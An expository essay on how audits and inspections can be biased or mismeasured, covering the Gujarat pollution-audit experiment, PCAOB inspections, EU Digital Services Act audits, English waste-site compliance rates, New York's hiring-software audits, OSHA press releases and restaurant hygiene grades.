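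The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them, so the system did not work by attracting firms that were more honest.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution at the new-system plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (standard error 0.10). A few extremely dirty old-system plants account for part of that difference, and capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduces it to 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

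The plants that cleaned up were mostly the ones furthest over the limit, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties explain why these plants responded most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

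Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, using strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Four changes in one package

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, because the sample was too small to test them separately. The comparison of false reports also comes from the final season, when accuracy pay was already in force. It is therefore unknown how much of the 80% reduction came from random assignment, central payment, re-measurement or accuracy pay.

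When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at new-system plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients in that group, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

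The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or hand some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors at random but paying them too little to take samples would be no better.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Each year, roughly a quarter to a third of the plants submitted no audit under either system. The worst polluters may have been among them, and better incentives for auditors can't improve the accuracy of audits that are never submitted.

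### Who pays, and who has visited before

International brands hire auditors to check that the factories supplying them follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Either the brand or the factory may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) covers nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid, when the team had been to that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men. An earlier summary, *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), also describes experienced and highly trained auditors, and teams that include women, as the most stringent.

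The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment and covers a different industry and many countries. It is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the auditors or the payment at random. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have a better factory, and a returning team may find fewer problems because the supplier fixed the ones the team found last time. Audit firms may also send their best auditors to the worst factories.

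Even so, the findings suggest that auditors become stricter as they gain experience of auditing but more lenient as they become familiar with a client. If so, an audit programme should keep its experienced auditors but move them between clients.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

American public companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not change that. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act instead restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors.

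Every year, the PCAOB inspects the six audit firms that have at least 100 public-company clients. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors check the work behind some of a firm's audits. A "Part I.A deficiency" means that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The company's accounts may still be correct, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

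| Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

The figures for all firms come from the PCAOB. In *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, Flook reports 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, the other three of the largest four. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, did far worse, at 34% and 33%.

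An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had focused on improving it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) finds such a large improvement implausible. It estimates the odds that the four firms' rate fell this much by chance at about 1 in 14,000, and calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%.

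The change in results may reflect changes at the PCAOB rather than in the firms' audits. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. A year earlier, the PCAOB had published a staff study of the improvement along with the results, but this time it published no such study. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to object, and the blog suggests that some may have persuaded the board to remove findings. The blog describes this as speculation, and the process is confidential.

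The profession's more general caution, in the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, is that inspectors choose particular audits and areas of risk, so the results may not represent all of a firm's work or be comparable from year to year. This applies to good results as much as bad ones, because an easier selection of audits could have lowered the rate even if neither the firms nor the inspectors had changed their standards.

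The results for BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding many problems. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) likewise reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected in 2025. But neither result dispels the suspicion that the PCAOB went easy on the largest and most influential firms. An overseer of auditors can come under pressure just as auditors can, so its budget and appointments need protection too.

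The PCAOB also examines how each firm controls the quality of its work. By law, it keeps any criticisms of these controls secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. In March 2026, the PCAOB published further parts of an earlier report because a firm had missed this deadline. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but their clients may rely on them for a year without knowing about a weakness.

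### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar idea to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to have an independent audit of its compliance with the Act at least once a year. The company hires the auditor, and EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* describes rules that make the company responsible for checking the auditor's independence.

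EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* records that every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

The results for individual duties look much better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, with positive opinions "with comments" making up the rest. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the results look. The three categories in its analysis add up to 100%, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

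The overall opinions are also hard to compare because auditors responded differently to open investigations by the European Commission, which enforces the Act. In the second round, X, formerly Twitter, received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of open investigations into those platforms.

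These auditors were willing to fail their clients when the test was clear. Unlike Gujarat's clean reports, 43% of the second-round reports contained a negative opinion on the duty to give people who report illegal content a prompt decision and tell them how to challenge it. Auditors had more difficulty with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to things like public health and civic debate.

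Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that first-round auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork when auditing compliance with those articles. At least three advised the platform to clarify when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one. Albert accepts that the Act offered few benchmarks, but points out that this left platforms largely free to define the standard themselves.

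The exception was FTI Consulting, which audited X and gave negative opinions on parts of both articles, even though the Commission was already investigating X over them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belonged to an industry group that advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, and BDO withheld them.

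The auditors' reason is that the Commission may hold confidential evidence that could change their conclusion. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and objects that they are withholding judgment where outside scrutiny matters most. Missing evidence is a real concern, but an auditor could still publish the tests it ran and what it found, and leave the legal conclusion to the Commission.

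Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, reviewed the third-round reports available by 1 December and found that many auditors again declined to judge areas that the Commission or national regulators were investigating. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's protection of minors and some other duties, and Deloitte excluded seven risks at the shopping site Shein. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

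X appears to have switched auditors to get a more lenient one, although nobody outside the company can be sure of its motives. AliExpress also changed auditors. KPMG audited it in the first round and withheld its opinion on systemic risks. By the third round its auditor was FTI, which said that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal and unsafe goods to be effective enough. Changing auditors doesn't always lead to a more lenient audit, but the DSA lets the platform decide whether to pick a stricter auditor or a more lenient one.

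### What each safeguard costs in scarce expertise

Some of the safeguards need very few extra experts, while others would use up a large share of those available.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator or other outside body assigns the auditor | The auditee rewarding leniency with repeat business | Someone must know which auditors can handle which auditees, or specialists will end up on simple jobs |
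| A central fund or the buyer pays | Bargaining over the report, and fees too low for real work | Little, though proper fees cost more |
| The auditee must change auditors after some years | Excessive familiarity | Each new auditor has to learn the auditee's business |
| A separate team repeats some of the checks | Invented or careless findings | People with the same skills and no stake in the result |
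| Auditors pay for false reports with fines or their licence | Dishonesty that only a large penalty would deter | Some firms may avoid hard questions or leave the market |
| Only accredited auditors may do the work | Incompetent auditors | Fewer eligible firms, and experts needed to assess them |

Rotating auditors can reduce the number of audits completed. Suppose a complex audit takes 60 staff-days and an auditor new to the client needs another 30 to learn how it works. With a new auditor every year, each audit takes 90 days. With a change every three years the average is 70, and with a change every ten years it is 63. If all qualified auditors have a combined 18,000 days a year, they can complete 200 audits with yearly rotation, 257 with three-year terms and 286 with ten-year terms. Shortening terms from ten years to three reduces the number of audits by about a tenth, and shortening them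 to one year reduces it by a further fifth.

Rotating auditors may also achieve little if the auditee picks the replacement. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but auditors still filed false reports. They were accredited, so they presumably knew how to measure pollution. Accreditation is more useful when the regulator is willing to withdraw it, because then the auditor has something to lose.

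Penalties and re-checks can partly replace each other. In the example of the auditor with 15 clients, doubling what the auditor loses when caught would halve the share of false reports that the regulator has to catch. That saves expert time where few people could repeat the work. But if Albert is right about the platform auditors' fear of liability, harsher penalties could also lead auditors to issue more reports with no conclusion, unless the rules specify when they may do so.

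Some economists expect large audit firms to protect their reputations even when clients choose them, because they would lose a lot of business in a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors may give better incentives for this reason, but they think recent American history shows that such a market is not reliable without oversight.

The main objection to assigning auditors is that managers may be more open with an auditor they chose, and that an auditor who has worked with a company for years knows where to look. Duflo and colleagues agree that an assignment should last longer than a year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because about nine in ten of the plants made textiles and the auditors took standard measurements. It would be much harder for a company whose work only two or three audit firms understand.

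It is less clear how much an auditor's access depends on its relationship with the auditee. In Gujarat, plants with an assigned auditor submitted audits about as often as the others, under a law that let the regulator close a plant for failing to submit one. X had chosen and paid FTI, but X failed to produce a separate assessment of its data-related risks that it claimed to have made. A legal duty to open the files may improve access more than the auditee's goodwill does. Where the audit is voluntary, as most outside testing of AI developers has been, the auditee can turn away an auditor it didn't choose. In that case, a regulator with few specialists could let the auditee name several acceptable firms, choose one by lot for a three-year term, and have another repeat a sample of the checks.

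## Calculating a compliance rate when many sites were not inspected

Even if every auditor reports honestly, an industry's published compliance rate can mislead when it includes sites that nobody inspected. The Environment Agency, which regulates waste and industrial sites in England, has reported for over a decade that at least 97% of them comply with their permits. The Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog that holds government bodies to account on environmental law, examined that figure in *A Review of Environment Agency Inspections in the Waste Operations and Installations Sector in England* (2026). It concluded from the same records that in 2022 the agency could be confident about the compliance of only around 64% of its sites.

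### How a site gets its band

Environment Agency officers score each permit breach they find by the harm it could reasonably be expected to cause. A breach scores 60 points if it could have a major impact on people or the environment, 31 if the impact could be significant, 4 if minor, and 0.1 if there would be none. A site's total for the calendar year puts it in one of six bands, and the total resets to zero each January.

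| Band | Points in the year | Sites in 2022 | How the agency's target counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9,179 | Compliant |
| B | 0.1 to 10 | 2,280 | Compliant |
| C | 10.1 to 30 | 511 | Compliant |
| D | 30.1 to 60 | 150 | Not compliant |
| E | 60.1 to 149.9 | 143 | Not compliant |
| F | Over 150 | 34 | Not compliant |

Bands A to C held 11,970 of the 12,297 sites (97.3%). But officers did no assessment of any kind at 3,607 sites (29%) that year. Those sites had no points, so the agency recorded them all in Band A.

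The Office for Environmental Protection suggests that the likely reason is fair billing. A site's band also sets its annual fee, which is 5% below the standard rate in Band A and three times the standard rate in Band F, and it would be unfair to charge extra to a site that nobody had checked. This rule is sensible for billing, and it did little harm to the statistics as long as officers inspected nearly every site each year, as the system's designers had assumed they would. In 2022, however, the agency lowered its target for the share of sites inspected from 100% to at least 70%.

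A smaller problem is that the agency counts Band C sites as compliant in its performance target, even though it says in its guidance that they "must improve in order to achieve permit compliance". A site with seven minor breaches, for example, has 28 points and falls in Band C.

### The lowest and highest rates the evidence allows

The reviewers did not publish the following ranges, which come from simple arithmetic on their figures. Subtracting the 29% of sites that nobody inspected from the reported 97% leaves 68%. If the inspections were accurate, true compliance by the agency's own definition was therefore between 68%, if none of the uninspected sites was in Bands A to C, and 97%, if all of them were. Treating Band C as a fail lowers both ends by four points, to 64% and 93%.

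The same calculation works for any inspectorate. If it examined a share c of its sites and a share p of those passed, the true rate lies between

c × p and c × p + (1 − c)

For the Environment Agency in 2022, c was 0.706 and p was 0.962. The width of the range is always 1 − c, the share of sites nobody examined.

| What counts as a pass | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Rate among inspected sites |
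|---|---|---|---|
| Bands A to C | 68% | 97% | 96% |
| Bands A and B | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| Band A only (no breach recorded) | 45% | 75% | 64% |

The 64% reported by the Office for Environmental Protection is the lowest possible rate in the second row. The office warns that this figure "does not imply that the remaining sites are non‑compliant". That is true of the 29% of sites that nobody inspected, but the other 7% were in Bands C to F, where officers had found breaches.

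The reviewers put the compliance rate among inspected sites at 96.2% by the agency's definition and about 90% without Band C. These sites were not a fair sample, because officers concentrated on poor performers. Walleys Quarry, a landfill site in Staffordshire, had more than 180 inspections between 2021 and 2024. If officers skipped sites they had good reason to trust, the true rate was higher than 96%. But the agency had no recent evidence that this trust was justified, and one inspection form in the review records a serious breach at a site that officers had not inspected for three years. Inspecting a random sample of the skipped sites would have shown whether they were more compliant.

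The default mattered more because the agency rates its performance green at 97% or above, amber from 95% to 96.9%, and red below 95%. The reported figure was green. Counting only inspected sites would have made it amber, and treating Band C as a fail as well would have made it red.

The agency would have missed its target if just over 40 of the 3,607 uninspected sites, about 1.2%, had been in Bands D to F. Among the sites it did inspect, 3.8% were in those bands. Because this measure counts every uninspected site as compliant, inspecting another site can lower the compliance rate but never raise it. The reviewers do not suggest that anyone skipped sites for this reason, but they point out that a record of success may have made it harder to argue for more money. Some officers told the reviewers that the agency had become too focused on the 97% figure.

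The agency's scorecard for 2024 later made the figure less clear by stating that 97% of the sites "assessed" that year were compliant. Counting only assessed sites would have been a real improvement in method. The Office for Environmental Protection checked the claim against public data and found that officers had assessed 8,790 of 11,296 sites, or 78%, and that 1,053 sites were in Bands C to F. About 88% of the assessed sites were therefore in Bands A or B. The agency replied that the scorecard's wording was an error and that it would clarify the basis of the calculation.

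If Band C counts as a fail, the same arithmetic gives a compliance rate of about 68% to 91% for 2024. This range is narrower than the one for 2022 because officers inspected more of the sites, although the two years' figures cover slightly different sets of industries.

### Whether the inspections were accurate

All these ranges assume that inspected sites in Band A were rated correctly. To test this, the reviewers read the forms that officers complete after each inspection. Their random sample, spread across the agency's 14 areas, consisted of 300 Band A sites whose only assessment in 2022 was one visit, and 100 sites in Bands A or B whose only assessment was remote. They also read about 1,200 forms from 2018 to 2022 for 90 sites that had been in Bands D to F.

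Three former Environment Agency officers graded the forms. They first graded the same five sites and compared results, compared again after ten more assessments, and rechecked 20 from each group at the end. The review acknowledges that the grades still depend on judgement. The grades also measure what was written on the forms, and a careful officer may fill in a form poorly.

| How much assurance the form gave that the site complied | One visit (Band A) | One remote assessment (Bands A and B) |
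|---|---|---|
| Good | 47% | 21% |
| Some, but limited or unclear | 27% | 22% |
| Little or none | 26% | 57% |

Officers commonly described a breach on the form but mistakenly gave it no score. This directly affected the compliance rate because the site stayed in Band A. Some of the remote "inspections" were automatic notices to operators who had missed the deadline for a quarterly return on the waste they handled. No officer had looked at how these sites were run, but the agency's system put them in Band B, as good performers.

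About 5,570 of the Band A sites in 2022 had been inspected. If 26% of those inspections gave no real assurance, the condition of roughly 1,450 more sites is unknown, and the lowest possible compliance rate falls from 64% to about 52%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the 26% comes from sites with a single visit, and other Band A sites had several visits or only a remote check.

Remote assessments made up 42% of all assessments in 2022. Of 5,911 cases between 2018 and 2023 in which a site had only remote assessments, 15 (0.3%) ended in a bad result, meaning Bands D to F, compared with 3.8% among all inspected sites. Officers may have chosen remote checks for the safer sites, which would explain part of the difference. But they told the reviewers that someone at a desk can't find prohibited waste hidden in a pile. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency did 80% of its waste inspections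 remotely during the pandemic and then went back to relying mainly on visits.

After finding a serious problem at one of the worst sites, officers fully checked at later inspections whether the operator had taken the required action in 51% of the cases examined, partly checked in 27% and did not check in 22%. Only 16% of the forms for these sites showed clearly that the operator had fixed the problem, though some operators may have done so without the officer recording it. Because points return to zero each January, a breach that the next officer doesn't look for no longer counts towards the site's score. The site then moves up a band and the national compliance rate rises, even if the operator has not fixed the problem.

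Other checks also give some reason for doubt. The workplace safety inspectorate, HSE, found significant breaches of safety law at 260 of the 610 waste sites it inspected in 2022/23, or 43%. This rate is not directly comparable with the permit compliance rate, because safety law differs from a waste permit and HSE chooses which sites to inspect. A more relevant 2019 campaign by the Environment Agency looked at how businesses classified the fine residue left after machines sort waste. They had labelled 99% of it non-hazardous, but none of the businesses the agency assessed had done the legally required checks to find out whether it was. A site can pass many general inspections before anyone checks how it classifies this residue.

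### Enough inspections, unevenly spread

The agency's officers each completed about two inspections a month on average, one on site and one remote. That is close to the rate at HSE, for similar reasons. Officers also deal with pollution incidents, complaints, appeals and waste crime, and the agency can call on them during floods. About 40% of the visits to well-run sites in the sample involved more than one officer, often apparently for training. Officers had few field days to count in the capacity formula, although people in the industry and the agency said a typical inspection took less than half a day. That estimate may leave out travel, preparation and writing the form.

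A shortage of assessments does not fully explain why 29% of sites had none in 2022. Officers completed 17,407 that year, enough to assess each of the roughly 12,300 sites once with about 5,000 left over. Instead, they assessed 8,681 sites an average of two times each. Some of the repeat assessments are easy to defend, since the agency expects to inspect a typical landfill about ten times a year. But the Office for Environmental Protection could find no clear plan for choosing which sites to leave out, and local teams and individual officers made many of those choices. Visiting every site in person would have been harder, because only 10,014 of the assessments took place on site.

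### The agency's reply

The Environment Agency mainly argues that the evidence is old. In *Environment Agency responds to OEP inspection concerns* (2026), an article on the trade news site letsrecycle.com, a spokesperson called it "historic data" and said the stronger oversight the watchdog wanted was already in place. Since September 2025, the agency has reviewed samples of inspection forms by sector, trained officers and managers to check the quality of the forms, and published new forms online. It is also introducing a computer system that requires officers to review unfinished actions from earlier inspections, which should help with the weak follow-up.

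These reforms address real faults, and it is too early to judge their effect. The data are old partly because the agency did not publish its 2022 scores until February 2024. The problem with the denominator also continued after 2022. Officers left 28% of sites unassessed in 2023 and about 22% in 2024, and better forms provide no evidence about those sites.

The agency also said that only 245 of its 7,283 waste site inspections in 2025 were remote, or about 3%. This figure and the 42% for 2022 may count different things. Most of the remote work in the review was checking reports and data that operators had sent in. What the agency calls a "remote site inspection" was already only 3% of all assessments in 2023, when remote work of every kind was 47%. If the 2025 figure leaves out data checks, little may have changed. Publishing the 2025 assessments by type would show whether practice has changed.

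### New York's hiring software, where nobody knows the denominator

The Environment Agency has a register of every site with a permit, but New York City has no equivalent list for Local Law 144. Since July 2023, this law has regulated software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

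The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. News reports that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist" were therefore wrong.

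Researchers who looked for the audits found few. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier search, *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Its own search, which continued until November 2024 and took hundreds of hours, found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage job applications, which often includes automated screening.

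The missing reports don't prove that almost every employer was breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer with no report on its website may use no such software, may use it but give more weight to a manager's judgement, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

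Suppose 5 of 100 large employers have posted an audit. Compliance is 100% if only those five use a tool that the law covers, but 10% if 50 employers do. The calculation of bounds used for the waste sites is little help because it requires the number of employers the law applies to. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered research into how these tools affect employees. If the researchers also count the employers that use them, they could supply part of the missing count of covered employers.

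Existing audits also have gaps. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in their 13 reports were above 0.8, but information was missing for a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law lets an audit leave out particular periods of data as long as it discloses the choice. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many tools could fall below 0.8, depending on the actual sex or ethnicity of applicants for whom it was not recorded.

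A compliance rate based only on inspected sites can be wrong because the uninspected sites may be different. Selection rates based only on people with complete records have the same weakness. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also selects 20 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If the 20 it selected were men and the 20 it rejected were women, the true rates are 70 out of 120 for men and 45 out of 120 for women, and the ratio is 0.64.

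Comparing one year with the next is also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found no public archive run by the city, and some employers and auditors overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

The city's own checks did little to fill these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's review implies a compliance rate of 97% (31 of 32 companies). If the 17 cases were all genuine and each involved a different company, the rate was 47% (15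 of 32). Both reviews covered all 32 companies, so the difference comes entirely from how carefully the reviewers looked. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

For other employers, the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how well employers complied. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including routing complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

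### A checklist for any published rate

Suppose an inspectorate announces that 94% of the care homes it oversees meet the required standard. A reader can find out how much evidence supports this claim by asking four questions.

1. Who is in the denominator? The register lists 1,000 homes, but the inspectorate left out 100 that opened recently. The 94% therefore means 846 homes out of 900.
2. How does the inspectorate count homes it did not examine? It has never inspected 200 of the 846 and passes them by default.
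3. How old is each finding? Another 100 of the passes date from inspections more than five years ago, so the present state of those homes is also unknown.
4. What counts as a pass? A further 46 homes passed on condition that they correct a breach.

That leaves 500 homes, or 50% of the register, with a recent and unconditional pass. Inspectors have found breaches at 100 homes, the 54 that failed and the 46 with conditions. The other 400 may or may not meet the standard, so between 50% and 90% of all homes meet it, if the inspectors were right about the homes they saw.

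## Deciding what to publish and who must act on it

Readers can answer those four questions about a compliance rate only if the inspectorate publishes enough information. An inspectorate with few staff saves work by publishing less, and many auditees would also prefer that it did.

### What an outsider can check at each level

Suppose inspectors visit a care home with 40 residents. They compare 20 medicine charts with the drugs in the trolley and find mistakes in eight. The staff rota shows one nurse on duty at night.

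| What the inspectorate publishes | What a resident's family would read | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Eight of 20 charts were wrong, and one nurse looked after 40 people at night | Whether the evidence supports the verdict, and whether the next visit finds fewer mistakes |
| Redacted report | The same, with the passage on staffing blacked out | The evidence that is left, and how much is missing if the cuts are marked |
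| Summary | The home did not manage medicines safely | Which problems inspectors saw, but not how big they were |
| Grade | "Requires improvement" | How the home compares with others, but not why |
| Date of the visit | Inspectors came on 4 March | Coverage, and how old the latest inspection is |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, including whether anyone came |

Publishing the dates costs almost nothing, and it lets outsiders work out how many sites have had no recent visit.

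An inspectorate can also tell the public less, without moving down the table, by publishing late. The National Audit Office found that the five criminal-justice inspectorates took two to eight months to publish after finishing their fieldwork in 2013/14. If an inspectorate visits each site every three years, the newest published finding on a site is on average 20 months old when reports take two months, and 26 months old when they take eight.

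An auditor with too few inspectors can publish fewer reports and put more of its findings in private letters. The inspectorate of the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, published about ten reports a year. In 2013/14 it also wrote 18 management reports that only the service saw. These may have helped prosecutors, but nobody else could tell whether the service acted on them.

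Findings can also become vaguer. If "eight of 20 charts" turns into "some records need attention", the next inspector has no figure to compare with, and the home can claim progress even if nothing has improved.

The most damaging change is to let the auditee approve the report before release, as AI developers have often been able to do with outside evaluators. Letting the auditee check a draft for factual errors is harmless and often useful, but a veto biases the public record. Suppose auditors complete 100 audits and find serious failings in 30, and the auditees block 20 of those 30 reports. The public sees 80 reports, of which ten (12.5%) describe serious failings, although the true rate is 30%. If the auditors had announced each audit at its start, readers would know that 20 reports were missing and that the true rate was between 10% and 30%.

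### Naming employers in the local paper

In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when it imposed a fine above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Two of its ten regions had done so since 2002. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson, one of the researchers who studied OSHA's targeting, used the cut-off to measure the publicity's effects.

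A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was above OSHA's cut-off for issuing a press release. OSHA did not apply the cut-off strictly, but crossing it raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points, from about 7%. Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the fined one.

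After a fine just above the cut-off, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at these neighbours (standard error 0.14), compared with an average of 2.3. Only about a quarter of those fines produced a press release that would not otherwise have appeared, so Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24 and estimated that one release reduced violations by 1.68 per visit, or 73% of the average.

That division also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a fifth of violations to all of them, so the 73% is not a precise forecast. Neither is the study's best-known figure, that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match one press release. The evidence that the releases had some effect is much stronger. The effect appears at every distance Johnson examined, though it shrinks to about 30% when he includes all workplaces within 50 kilometres.

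Another possible weakness is that inspectors can only record violations at places they visit. If the most dangerous neighbours cleaned up and so avoided the accidents that bring inspectors, the remaining inspections would no longer be comparable. Johnson therefore also looked only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. In these, fines at neighbours were about 10% lower after a fine above the cut-off, compared with about 13% lower in all inspections. The 10% drop narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is close enough to 13% to suggest that the selection of workplaces does not explain the finding.

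The effect was as large in the third year as in the first six months. It also extended to rules that the named employer had not broken, so neighbouring employers were doing more than learning what inspectors were looking for. Other employers could read about the fines in the newspaper, whereas OSHA did not disclose its target lists.

Employers seem to have feared their workers. In counties where unions were common, a press release cut violations within ten kilometres by an estimated 1.77 per visit, while the estimated effect was zero where unions were rare. Customers may matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of Starbucks, which dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's safety violations.

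Naming had less effect on American colleges. From 2011 the Department of Education published yearly lists of the colleges with the steepest price rises. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges just above and just below the lists' threshold and found no consistent effect on prices or enrolment. The lists carried no penalty, and a student halfway through a degree can't easily leave over a fee increase.

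### Restaurant grades and the illnesses they may not have prevented

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results in this form.

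Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used inspection records, tax data for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions to study the effect of the grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

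Restaurants' scores can rise without their kitchens getting cleaner, because an inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may be tempted to add a point. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% in 2003, and lenient scoring could account for some of the increase. Jin and Leslie therefore turned to hospital records, and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

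This finding became a standard argument for publishing grades. Nearly 30 places around the world introduced restaurant grading in the following years. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues obtained hospital data for 1983 to 2009, while the original study had used only 1995 to 1999. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California shortly before the grade cards were introduced. Illness was already falling from this peak when grading began. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect."

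In their reply, Jin and Leslie defended their original conclusion but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) persuasively objected that grading in one county would have had to cut illness by a fifth across the whole region almost at once. The evidence that grades changed where people ate is still good, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

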